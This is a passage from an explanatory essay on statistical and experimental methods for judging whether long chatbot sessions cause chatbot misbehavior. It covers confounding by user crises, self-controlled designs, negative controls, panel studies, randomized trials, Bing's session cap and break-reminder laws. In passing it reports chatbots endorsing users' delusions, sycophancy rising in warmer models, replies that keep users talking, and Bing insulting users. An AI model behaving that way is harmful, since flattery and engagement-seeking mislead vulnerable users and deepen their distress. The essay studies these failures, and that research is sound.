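That rules out a shift between the five categories but not within them. A message about a bad day and a message about wanting to disappear could both count as internal distress, and people may disclose more serious things in the fourth week. The one aspect of disclosure the researchers could measure changed in a way that would hide part of the decline, but they could not exclude deeper changes. The group may also have changed, since 110 people with one conversation a week would have produced 440 conversations over four weeks. Asking fewer follow-up questions is also not misbehavior by itself, and a referral may be the right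 response to a worsening crisis.

A comparison between users suggests that the message categories are too coarse. When users wrote about outside events, GPT-4.1 asked follow-up questions 27 percentage points less often if they had high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness than if they had low scores. The researchers call this result exploratory. If the model never saw the questionnaires, the difference must come from what these users wrote, so messages in the same category differed in ways that affected the reply.

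### What adjustment cannot fix

Distress that a user never types is the hardest problem. Comparing identical conversations would remove its influence on the model's replies, but analysts have to compare summaries, which may leave the bias that Fresh and Shin describe. If the outcome is the user's condition a week later, unspoken distress matters even when the text is identical, because it can both prolong the conversation and lead to a crisis afterward.

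Poor measurement of vulnerability leaves some confounding in place, and in the opening example even small errors change the result substantially. If the records misclassify 10 of the 100 vulnerable users as not vulnerable, regardless of session length, the standardized ratio is 2.9 instead of 2. If they misclassify half, it is 6.6. This happens because a few unrecognized vulnerable users can account for most of the failures in a group where failures are otherwise rare.

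Available measures are probably worse than that. Shimgekar and colleagues inferred vulnerability from the communities where people posted. When two annotators read 100 of the posts, their labels matched this classification for only 80%. Sharma and colleagues rated vulnerability from the conversation itself. Their ratings are useful for finding cases but unsuitable for adjustment, for the reasons given earlier.

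An analyst can at least calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result away. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed the E-value for this purpose. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For the adjusted ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. An unmeasured trait could explain the whole doubling if, after adjustment for recorded vulnerability, it were 3.4 times as common among users in long sessions and multiplied the risk of failure by 3.4. If either association were weaker than that, the other would have to be stronger to explain the doubling.

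Whether an E-value of 3.4 is reassuring depends on what other confounders the records might be missing. In the example, recorded vulnerability is 8.5 times as common in long sessions as in short ones and multiplies the failure rate by 50. If the records contain only past diagnoses, an unrecorded acute crisis could easily exceed 3.4 on both measures. VanderWeele and Ding also caution that the E-value covers only confounding, not errors of measurement or selection.

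Confounding that recurs throughout a session can produce the same bias with weaker associations at each point. In a simulation with two periods and a risk ratio of 1.73, Sium found that the E-value fell from 2.85 for confounding in one period to 1.96 for confounding in both. By the same formula, a recurring confounder such as the user's mood could explain away a risk ratio of 2 with associations of about 1.1 at each of 100 turns, provided the biases multiply as Sium assumes.

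Lack of overlap is a different problem, which better records would not fix. Very long sessions may include almost no calm users. If only one of the 900 other users in the opening example had long sessions, that person would have a weight of 900. At a rate of 0.2 failures per 1,000 turns, this person would most likely encounter no failures, and the weighted ratio would be about 1.7. A single failure would raise it to 3.2. *Adaptive Orthogonalization for Stable Estimation of the Effects of Time-Varying Treatments* (2025) notes that with so little overlap, weights can adjust poorly even when the model used to calculate them is correct.

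If none of the 900 had long sessions, the software would still produce an answer, a ratio of 17, but it would be comparing vulnerable users in long sessions with a mixture of all users in short ones. Robins and colleagues give a similar example and advise against using their method when everyone in some group is certain to have the same exposure.

In the earlier example of sessions that end at different rates, an analyst could compare ordinary and distressed users up to about turn 30. Almost no ordinary users would remain at turn 100, so any estimate for them at that point would come from a regression's assumptions.

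## Comparing each user with themselves

Matching and weighting adjust only for traits that appear in the records. Comparing a person's long sessions with the same person's short ones also adjusts for unrecorded traits, provided they stay the same. Someone who has had schizophrenia for ten years has it in both kinds of session, so having the illness cannot explain why the chatbot fails more often in one kind than the other.

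Epidemiologists call such studies self-controlled and use them mainly to look for side effects of drugs and vaccines. *Core Concepts* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a review of these designs, describes them as most suitable for brief exposures and sudden outcomes. Chatbot logs fit well at first sight, since even a long session is a brief exposure and the log records when each bad reply occurred.

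### User fixed effects and the self-controlled case series

A user fixed effect is a separate term for each user in a regression, which absorbs everything about that person that doesn't change. *A comparison of estimators from self-controlled case series* gives the model for counts of events:

expected events = *t* × exp(φ + β*X*).

Here *t* is the length of a period, *X* is 1 if the period is exposed and 0 if not, and φ sets the user's own baseline rate. The rate ratio, RR, is exp(β). For a user with a given total number of events, the share expected to fall in exposed time is

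*t*₁ × RR / (*t*₁ × RR + *t*₀),

where *t*₁ is exposed time and *t*₀ is unexposed time. The baseline multiplies every term and cancels, so the analyst never has to estimate it.

Suppose a user receives 4 bad replies in 20 hours spent past turn 50 of a session, and 9 in 180 other hours of chatting. The rates are 0.2 and 0.05 per hour, so the rate ratio is 4. A more vulnerable user with ten times as many bad replies in both kinds of hours would have the same ratio. The estimate for a single user is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 14 even if the bad replies are independent.

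The self-controlled case series combines many such users. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* credits the method to Farrington, who introduced it in 1995, initially to study vaccines. Each user has one row for each period:

| User | Past turn 50? | Hours | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 20 | 4 |
| 1 | No | 180 | 9 |
| 2 | Yes | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | No | 40 | 2 |

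The second user's ratio is 2. A conditional Poisson regression, which applies the formula above to every user at once, gives a combined ratio of about 3.5, which is closer to the first user's ratio because that user had more failures. If people type faster late in a session, the analyst should count turns instead of hours, or the ratio will partly measure typing speed.

Only users who received at least one bad reply and passed turn 50 contribute to the estimate, so it describes a selected group. It also doesn't give the absolute risk. The ratio would be 4 whether failures rose from one to four per thousand turns or from one to four per million.

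### The case-crossover design

Maclure developed the case-crossover design in 1991, according to *A protocol for investigation of the effects of outdoor air pollution*. Researchers using it start from an event and check whether the person was exposed more often just before it than at some other time. In an early application described in *A formal causal interpretation of the case-crossover design*, researchers asked heart attack survivors about their physical activity and counted the hour after vigorous exertion as exposed time.

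The dataset needs only three columns: the person, whether the row covers the period before the event or a control period, and whether the person was exposed during that period. Bots and colleagues describe a study of an antibiotic and heart attacks that compared the 14 days before each heart attack with 100 other 14-day periods, so each patient had up to 101 rows.

In a chatbot study, the event could be the chatbot's first serious failure with a user, and the control could be a reply to the same user on an earlier day. The exposure is whether the reply comes after turn 50. Suppose the results for 100 users are as follows.

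| | Control reply past turn 50 | Control reply not past turn 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure past turn 50 | 18 | 30 |
| Failure not past turn 50 | 12 | 40 |

Thirty users were exposed only at the failure and 12 only at the control reply, so the odds ratio is 30/12 = 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 4.9. The other 58 users had the same exposure both times, so they don't affect the odds ratio. When each person has several control periods, analysts use conditional logistic regression or the Mantel–Haenszel method, which combines the within-person comparisons.

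The choice of control period can bias the comparison. *Triggers for an episode of sudden onset low back pain* describes a plan to compare the two hours before the pain began with two-hour periods one and two days earlier. Matching the time of day like this would be a mistake for chatbots if the user was asleep or at work during the control period. Suppose 30% of a user's replies come past turn 50, failures are equally likely at every turn, and the user is chatting in only half of the control periods. Then the user is past turn 50 at 30% of failures but in only 15% of control periods, which gives an odds ratio of 2.4 even though turn number has no effect. The analyst should therefore use individual replies as controls instead of time periods.

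Sessions may also get longer as people get used to a chatbot, so exposure would be more common at the failure than at an earlier control reply. The case-time-control design estimates this trend from users who had no failure. If these users' odds of being past turn 50 rose by a factor of 1.25 between the same two dates, the corrected odds ratio is 2.5 / 1.25 = 2. The correction works only if sessions lengthened equally for users with and without failures, which is doubtful if the users with failures were becoming ill.

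### A crisis that lasts one night

Self-controlled designs remove confounding by personality, lasting illness and anything else that stays constant over the study, but not by short-term factors, such as a crisis that begins partway through.

In this invented example, one user is in crisis during 1,000 of 10,000 turns. The chatbot fails in 1% of replies during a crisis and 0.1% of replies at other times, however long the session has lasted.

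| User's state | Turns 1–50 | Failures | Turns after 50 | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 500 | 5 | 500 | 5 |
| No crisis | 8,100 | 8.1 | 900 | 0.9 |
| Total | 8,600 | 13.1 | 1,400 | 5.9 |

The failure rate is 0.15% in the first 50 turns and 0.42% later, a ratio of 2.8. Adding a user fixed effect doesn't change this ratio, because all the turns come from one person. The E-value is 5, which means a confounder could explain the whole ratio if it were at least five times as common among late turns and multiplied the risk of failure by at least five. The crisis meets both conditions, because it is about six times as common among late turns as among early ones and multiplies the risk by ten.

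Drug researchers have the same problem. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* (Trang, Bazelier and colleagues, 2026) cites a case series in which penicillin appeared to cause blood clots. Penicillin has no established link with clots, but people take it for respiratory infections, which raise the risk of clots.

Crises probably do lead people to chatbots. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often described turning to them when they were lonely, grieving or going through a breakup.

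An analyst could instead compare early and late turns of the same session. This removes confounding from a crisis that stays constant all evening, but late turns always follow early ones, so a user's tiredness or mounting panic would look like an effect of length. Bots and colleagues warn that confounding by factors that change over time is especially likely when the exposed periods all come before or all come after the unexposed ones.

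### When misbehavior leads to more exposure

The self-controlled case series uses time before and after an event, and it assumes that the event doesn't change later exposure. This assumption may not hold for chatbots, since the goodbye experiments found that some replies keep people talking.

Suppose 1,000 users have one session each. The chatbot endorses a delusion within the first 50 turns in 100 sessions, and all of those users continue to turn 100, as do 100 of the other 900. The chance of an endorsement between turns 51 and 100 is again 10%, so 20 of the 200 remaining users receive one. Only these 200 have both unexposed turns (1 to 50) and exposed turns (51 to 100), so the analyst compares 100 endorsements in their first 50 turns with 20 in their next 50. The resulting rate ratio of 0.2 makes long sessions look safer, although the risk was 10% in both periods.

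Trang and colleagues note that the estimate is too low when events make later exposure more likely. A crisis biases it upward, so a ratio near 1 could result from two large errors that offset each other.

A simple check is to plot when events occur relative to the start of exposure. *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* found fewer events in the 28 days before vaccination, which suggests that people who fell ill were less likely to then be vaccinated. In chatbot logs, a cluster of failures shortly before users pass turn 50 would suggest that failures keep people talking, though a user's worsening crisis could also cause it.

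Each remedy has a drawback. Researchers can remove the time just before exposure from the baseline. *Risk of herpes zoster after exposure to varicella* explains why this can be necessary: someone with shingles can give another person chickenpox and then be exposed to it, so shingles can precede the exposure suspected of affecting it. For chatbots, this would mean dropping the first 50 turns of every session that becomes long and using only short sessions as the baseline. But if failures prolong sessions, the short sessions are the ones without failures. In the example, the 800 sessions that ended early contain no failures, so the baseline rate would be zero and long sessions would look infinitely worse.

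Another option is to start observing each person when the exposure begins. *A self-controlled case series study to measure the risk of SARS-CoV-2 infection* did this for people who attended sports and cultural events, because a positive test would have kept them away. A chatbot study could start at turn 51 of a user's first long session and use that user's later short sessions as the baseline. Earlier events could then not distort the comparison by leading the user to enter it, but a failure during the first long session could still lead to more long sessions.

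A case-crossover study avoids the problem better if it takes its control reply from before the chatbot's first failure with that user, since that failure cannot have lengthened an earlier session. But this design uses only one failure per user, and milder flattery that didn't count as a failure may already have prolonged the control session.

### Memory and repeated failures

Self-controlled designs also assume that the effect of an exposure fades before the control period. Chatbot memory can violate this assumption by adding text from a long session to later prompts. Suppose a user's failure rate is normally 0.05 per hour and rises to 0.2 in long sessions. If remembered text raises the rate to 0.1 in 60 of the 180 hours outside long sessions, the baseline rate averages 0.067, and the measured ratio is 3 instead of 4.

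Drug researchers leave a gap between exposed and control periods. Bots and colleagues describe a study of antibiotics and damage to the aorta that used a 30-day gap. A drug leaves the body on a fairly predictable schedule, but a chatbot may use a stored summary for months, so checking what was in the prompt is more useful than waiting. A company could restrict the baseline to replies whose prompts contained nothing from a long session, while outside researchers could ask volunteers to turn memory off. Turning memory off would remove the bias, but the result would not apply to accounts that use memory. Starting observation at the first long session makes the problem worse, because memory could then contain that session throughout the baseline.

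The case series also requires failures to be either rare or independent. In a delusional spiral, endorsements are neither rare nor independent, since each makes the next more likely. Trang and colleagues suggest counting only the first event in each episode when events cluster but the episodes are independent. For a chatbot without memory, an episode could be a session. With memory, one session can influence the next, so the analyst may have to count only each user's first failure, provided that few users ever have one.

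The last assumption is that an event doesn't end the user's observation period. It fails if users delete their accounts or die by suicide after a frightening reply.

### Timestamps where nothing happened

A study of web browsing shows how much short-term confounding can remain when each person is compared with themselves. *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics* (Iannelli, 2026) gives the example of someone planning a trip who looks at several hotel pages, asks a chatbot which neighborhood is safest and then runs three searches. A study that measures activity only from the chatbot's answer onward would attribute those searches to the answer, although the person was already planning the trip and would probably have run many of them anyway.

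The data came from people who had agreed to share their web activity. The analysis counted Google searches in the 30 minutes after an answer from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity or Claude. It included only the 4.5% of answers that came after at least five page views in the previous half hour and no other AI answer in the previous hour.

Iannelli then inserted "inert timestamps" at moments when the same person had been browsing in a similar way, in the same month and part of the day, but had received no AI answer. Nothing happened at these moments, so they could not have caused any searches. If *R* is the search rate after real answers, *P* the rate after inert timestamps and *Q* the person's rate at ordinary moments, the share of the apparent effect that inert timestamps reproduce is

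(*P* − *Q*) / (*R* − *Q*).

People searched at 4.4 times their ordinary rate after real answers and 3.6 times after inert timestamps. Subtracting the ordinary rate leaves increases of 3.4 and 2.6, so what people were already doing accounted for 2.6/3.4, or 76%, of the apparent effect, with a 95% interval from 64% to 88%. Stable traits could not explain it, because the ordinary moments came from the same people.

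Comparing users with others who had been similarly active over the previous 30 days didn't help either, because inert timestamps still reproduced 75% of the excess. A before-and-after comparison was misleading in a different way. Users searched even more in the half hour before an AI answer than after it, so the answers would appear to cut searching by about half. Inert timestamps showed about four fifths of the same drop.

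The best results came from comparing each answer with moments when the same person's recent activity had been similar. The excess fell from 2.87 searches per hour to 0.79, and inert timestamps reproduced only 7% of what remained, with an interval from −34% to 34%. That interval is too wide to show that the bias was gone. In simulations where the event had no effect but its timing depended on details the matching ignored, matching produced a false effect. A check with one realistic set of inert timestamps could not detect this error. The check could detect it only with coarser matching and 50 to 200 times as many inert timestamps as real events, and even then it was unreliable for some kinds of event.

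The 76% applies to searches after a small minority of AI answers, and we can't infer the corresponding share for misbehavior from it. Across the 16 kinds of web activity in the study, the share ranged from 16% to 76%.

A formula in the paper gives the bias from a hidden state that affects both exposure and outcome:

bias = Δ × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *q*(1 − *q*) / [π(1 − π)].

In the crisis example, *q*, the share of turns that fall in a crisis, is 10%, and Δ, the difference in failure rates between crisis turns and others, is 0.9 percentage points. The probability that a turn comes after turn 50 is *p*₁ = 50% in a crisis, *p*₀ = 10% otherwise and π = 14% overall. The bias is 0.27 percentage points, which is the entire difference in failure rates between early and late turns. The bias disappears if we can tell for certain from the logs whether the user is in crisis, because *q* is then either 0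 or 1 at every turn.

### Negative controls for misbehavior

Inert timestamps are one kind of negative control, an exposure or outcome that shares the suspected bias but not the causal link being studied. Trang and colleagues give the example of swimmer's ear in a study of COVID-19 vaccines and heart inflammation. There is no evidence that vaccines cause swimmer's ear, but infections and lockdowns could affect how often each condition occurs. If swimmer's ear also became more common after vaccination, the researchers would have reason to doubt the result for heart inflammation.

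To test whether misbehavior prolongs sessions, a researcher could adapt the inert timestamps as follows:

1. Find replies that endorse a delusion after at least 20 turns without an endorsement.
2. For each one, find moments in the same user's other sessions with a similar turn number, time of day, typing speed and recent signs of distress, but no endorsement.
3. Count the turns in the following hour after the endorsements, after the inert moments and after the user's replies in general.
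4. Calculate the share of the excess that the inert moments reproduce.

As with any matching, only messages sent before the moment in question should count.

Testing whether long sessions cause misbehavior requires different control moments, such as replies from short sessions that the user finished earlier the same evening. The long session cannot have affected those replies because it had not started, but a crisis already under way could have. Suppose the chatbot fails in 0.1% of its ordinary replies to a user, 0.4% of replies in these earlier short sessions and 0.6% of replies past turn 50. The earlier sessions then show (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.1) = 60% of the increase seen past turn 50, which suggests that much of the increase comes from the user's state that evening.

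This control would miss a crisis that began during the long session. It could also exaggerate the role of the crisis if a bad reply in the short session made the user come back and talk for hours.

Rare failures make any such control imprecise. At the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4 replies that reinforce delusions, about 5 per 100,000, even 100,000 control replies might contain only a handful. Trang and colleagues caution that a negative control can show nothing because it has too few events, or because two biases cancel. Even a perfect match on everything in the logs would not establish causation. Iannelli constructs two imaginary worlds, one where AI answers cause searches and one where they don't, that produce identical logs, so no check that uses only the logs can tell them apart.

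### Panel and diary studies

Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can separate differences between people from changes within each person, which a single survey mixes together. Suppose Anna usually chats for one hour a day and rates her loneliness at 3 out of 10, while Ben usually chats for four hours and rates his at 7. On days when either of them chats for an extra hour, their loneliness is one point lower. Ben chats more and is lonelier than Anna, but both are less lonely on days when they chat more than usual.

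A random-intercept cross-lagged panel model makes this separation. As *Adolescents' offline meetings with online contacts* explains, it splits each measurement into the person's usual level and a deviation from it. If *l* and *u* are the deviations in loneliness and chatbot use, the model predicts the next survey's loneliness from

*l*ₜ₊₁ = *a* × *l*ₜ + *b* × *u*ₜ + error.

The coefficient *b* is the within-person estimate. In *Smartphone Dependence, Sleep Quality, and Suicidal Ideation Across Adolescence*, the correlation between teenagers' usual smartphone dependence and their usual suicidal thoughts was 0.32. An older kind of panel model doesn't separate usual levels from deviations, so its estimate of an effect over time can include part of such a correlation.

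Most research on chatbots has not separated differences between people from changes within them. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared Character.AI users with one another and found that those who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if their use was intense. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed 1,200 Chinese students three times, about eight weeks apart, but the random-intercept model failed to converge. In the older model, students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third, but feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety at the next survey. Hu acknowledges that this model cannot strictly separate differences between students from changes within them.

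*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after about a year. Intense use tended to persist (standardized coefficient 0.43). After adjustment for earlier well-being, each additional standard deviation of initial intensity was associated, through continued use, with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. The remaining direct association was also −0.03 and was not statistically significant.

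These effects are small, and even after adjustment they aren't within-person estimates. The follow-up survey measured continued use and well-being at the same time, so a bad month could have affected both. The same applies to the study's finding that intense users spent less time with other people in person.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* provides stronger evidence of change over time. Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in four countries four times over a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants took part in all four surveys. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and greater use was followed by greater isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, only the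 first link appeared. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that this measure reflects a more stable self-image, which chatbot use would be less likely to change.

Loneliness could be both a cause and a result of heavy use, so both directions matter for long sessions. But the isolation result rests on a single survey question, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory. They also found no increase in chatbot use after major life events such as a breakup or a move. This is weak evidence that crises don't drive heavy use, since answers about the past four months would barely reflect one night of heavy use during a crisis.

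*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months and modeled change over time. Asking ChatGPT questions and seeking its advice were indirectly associated with lower well-being through increased loneliness. Modeling change helps control for stable differences between people, but a bereavement during those six months could still increase both loneliness and requests for advice.

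Diaries can follow people closely enough to record a crisis, but the comparison also needs entries from ordinary moments. In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, participants used two therapy chatbots for two weeks each and recorded emotionally significant moments. This suits the study's aim of understanding the experience, but it leaves no uneventful sessions for comparison. The researchers also measured well-being only every two weeks.

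These studies concern loneliness, well-being or personal experience, not how often a chatbot misbehaves. Researchers could ask volunteers to rate their distress every evening before opening the chatbot, then score that night's logged replies for misbehavior. They could compare nights when the same person reported the same distress but chatted for different lengths of time. Distress that began after the rating would still confound the result, and a second rating during the session could reflect the chatbot's replies.

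## Randomized trials and outside changes in how long people chat

A crisis that starts after the evening's rating can bias the results of a diary study, but it can't affect which group a person is randomly assigned to in a trial. Several trials have now randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot, but in most of them participants still chose how long to talk.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

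In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with one of three tasks (open-ended conversation, a daily personal prompt or a daily non-personal prompt).

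Questionnaires measured users' loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use with harmful consequences). None of these is a misbehavior rate, because someone can come to depend on a chatbot that never misbehaves.

Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages from 1 to 28 minutes. At the end of the study, those who chatted more were more dependent on the chatbot (regression coefficient β = 0.10), lonelier (0.03) and less social (−0.05), and had more problematic use (0.04), after adjustment for their initial scores. But participants chose their own daily time, so these are not randomized effects. Someone whose marriage broke down in the second week might have chatted more and become lonelier as a result. Dependence and problematic use were also first measured after a week of chatting, which may already have affected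 them. The abstract describes a correlation, although a heading in the paper states that daily usage "impacts" loneliness.

Confounding can affect even the comparison between modes, which the trial assigned at random. People spent 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. The main analysis held daily time constant and found voice users less lonely and less dependent than text users. Because the mode affected how long people chatted, holding time constant partly undoes the randomization. People who typed for ten minutes a day without an expressive voice to keep them engaged may have been needier than people who talked for ten minutes, which would make text look worse at equal durations. Comparing everyone by assigned mode, regardless of daily time, would avoid this problem.

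Loneliness fell slightly across the study as a whole, but every participant used a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain this.

An exploratory analysis came closer to measuring misbehavior. A language model classified 14.2% of the chatbot's messages as ignoring the user's boundaries in the engaging voice mode, compared with 3.2% in text. This gap can't be due to different kinds of users, but it might reflect differences in their conversations. Fang and colleagues suggest that the voice chatbot may have cut people off before they finished speaking.

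### Warmth, persona and abstinence

Besides memory, as described earlier, Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial randomized how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user. The researchers added a "steering vector", an adjustment to the model's internal activations, at one of five strengths from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (warm and personal). They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional matters or UK policy, and participants then picked topics from a menu. Everyone had the same schedule of 5 to 10 minutes each weekday.

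Attachment to the model and interest in future AI companionship peaked at a strength of +0.5 and were lower at +1, so a trial with only the two extremes would have missed the peak. Kirk and colleagues found that sadness at the end of the week's conversations was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the warm settings than with the cold ones. They detected no difference in emotional or social health.

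This trial varied the AI's warmth, not the amount of exposure. To study exposure, the researchers ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had only one session. The odds that a participant chose to say goodbye to the AI were twice as high after a month as after one session. But the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, and they label this comparison non-causal.

In standard tests without human participants, the model's sycophancy rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of strengths than participants encountered. A warmer model may therefore be both more attractive and more likely to agree with a delusion.

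*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on whether warmth also prolongs use of Agnes AI, a Singapore-based chatbot platform. The researchers randomly gave 9,586 new users either a warm persona or a concise, neutral one for 18 days, with the same underlying model. The warm persona increased the number of turns by 24%, total time by 11% and the number of sessions by 8%. This extends the evidence from the goodbye experiments to more than two weeks of ordinary use, though the researchers did not score misbehavior.

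They also divided users by their opening message, which the persona could not have influenced. In the first session, the warm persona increased the number of turns by about 16% both for people who opened with small talk and for those exploring a subject. It had no significant effect on people who arrived with a task.

In the most direct test of how the amount of use affects people, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants to enforce this. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. Two weeks after the trial, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations, but 76% of the 14-day group answered that survey compared with 66% of the one-day group, so differences in who replied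 may have contributed.

This supports the idea that AI use can make people lonelier, at least among people willing to give it up for $40 a week. However, those who had used AI for more minutes a day did not benefit more from giving it up, though one might expect them to if the association in Fang and colleagues' study were causal. The trial also can't show whether one 200-turn session is worse than ten 20-turn sessions, since it removed both.

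Another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), assigned people to use either a companion chatbot or word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports that the trial had 183 participants and that a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming. Heavy companion use outside a trial may therefore depend more on who the users are than the chatbot's reputation for being habit-forming suggests, though 21 days of assigned use is a poor model of a habit that someone chose.

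### Assigning a model, a cap or a reminder

A company that wanted to know why long sessions go wrong could randomize the model, the maximum session length or whether users see a suggestion to take a break, and each experiment would answer a different question.

Assigning models to users at random lets a company measure the policy effect, but it does not make the long sessions comparable. Suppose a company assigns 1,000 users to each of two models, and 100 in each group are vulnerable. With either model, the risk per turn is always 1% for vulnerable users and 0.1% for other users. Model B is more entertaining, so more of the users who aren't vulnerable stay for long sessions.

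| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users past turn 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Other users past turn 50 | 90 | 450 |
| Average per-turn risk at that point | 0.42% | 0.19% |

An analyst who looked only at long sessions would conclude that model A is more than twice as dangerous, even though each user's risk per turn would be the same with either model. The coin flip made the groups alike at turn 1, but the models then affected who kept chatting. The analyst should instead compare everyone assigned to each model, or subgroups defined before the first reply, as Li and colleagues did.

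The same caution applies within a single group of a trial. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) reports that longer chatbot sessions were correlated with a stronger feeling of accountability (0.22), but hardly at all with progress toward the goal (0.09). The researchers treat both correlations as descriptive because participants in the chatbot group decided how long to talk.

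Randomly assigning a session cap measures the effect of the cap, including whatever users do once they reach it. Most sessions would end before a 20-turn cap, so a company could wait until a session reaches turn 20 and then randomize whether the cap applies. Studying only these sessions does not bias the comparison, because the selection happens before the randomization, but the result would apply only to sessions that reach turn 20.

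A session that ends at turn 20 can't contain any later failures, so the outcome has to cover the user's later sessions too, for example by counting all harmful replies in the following 24 hours. A third group could keep talking while the software removes earlier text from the model's context. Comparing this group with the uncapped one would show how much the accumulated context matters, although users might notice that the chatbot no longer has the earlier text and write differently.

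An abrupt ending may itself cause harm. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* cites evidence that imposed endings in psychotherapy are associated with worse outcomes, and proposes experiments that compare ways of ending a conversation. Trials that cap session length should also measure how participants are doing the next day.

Randomly assigning a break reminder lets researchers measure the effect of seeing it, whether or not the user stops. With one further assumption about how the reminder works, they can also estimate the effect of continuing to talk.

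### Microsoft's cap on Bing

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their own state. The best-known candidate for chatbot sessions is Microsoft's February 2023 limit on its Bing chatbot. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, very long sessions could confuse the model, so the company capped use at five turns per session and 50 per day. The software cleared the context at the end of each session.

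The cap applied to the "early previewers" who then had access, apparently all at once, so there was no uncapped group for comparison. A before-and-after comparison would be unreliable because the cap followed widely reported conversations in which Bing had insulted users or professed love. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* describes several. The publicity probably attracted people who wanted to provoke the chatbot themselves, and after the cap they had only five turns to try.

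The failure rate in the first five turns could have been used to check whether anything besides conversation length had changed. The cap did not change how much conversation history the model had at turn 3, for example, so a different failure rate at that turn would have suggested new users, a revised model or people hurrying to make their point.

Microsoft soon relaxed the limit, which could have provided several smaller natural experiments, but other features were changing too. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* reports that the limit rose from six turns to eight in the same week as several new features arrived, around the time that users became able to choose the tone of Bing's replies. The limit was ten turns by March 8, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*.

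Microsoft gave only rough usage figures in its announcement. The "vast majority" of users found their answers within five turns, and about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The cap shows that Microsoft believed long sessions were a problem, but the company gave no misbehavior rates from before or after the change, so the episode doesn't show how much the cap helped.

### Reminders from companies and legislatures

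OpenAI introduced break reminders in ChatGPT on August 4, 2025. The pop-up shown in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) reads "You've been chatting a while", followed by a question about whether this is a good time for a break. One button reads "Keep chatting". OpenAI did not state how long a session had to be to trigger a reminder, and said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appeared.

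Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5, so a change in long sessions that month could have come from the reminders or the new model. By October, OpenAI had updated the default model again, expanded access to crisis hotlines and begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models. It published no figures on how many people stopped after a reminder, or on how often the chatbot misbehaved with those who continued.

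Laws could make better natural experiments because they start on fixed dates and apply in some states but not others. New York's rule took effect on November 5, 2025. As quoted in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), it requires AI companions to tell users at the start, and at least every three hours, that they are not communicating with a human. It does not require them to suggest taking a break. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires that suggestion every three hours, but only for users the company knows are minors.

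Analysts could compare minors in California with minors elsewhere, before and after the law. But the California law also requires protocols for suicidal users and limits on sexual content for minors, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of all these requirements. If a company introduced the same reminder nationwide, there would be no comparison group. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a Virginia legislative commission, counts 16 state chatbot laws signed in 2026 and notes that several states modeled their proposals on California's. As more states adopt similar rules, fewer remain for comparison.

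Another approach is to check whether the share of people who stop chatting jumps at the three-hour mark. There is no reason for users' moods to change at exactly that moment, so a sudden jump would be an effect of the notice. However, few sessions last that long, and the people still talking afterward would again be a selected group.

No suitable data are available yet. California's annual reports begin on July 1, 2027, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. They will include the number of crisis referrals but no personal user information, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains. Researchers can't tell from a count of referrals how many conversations needed one, how long those conversations lasted or what the chatbot wrote.

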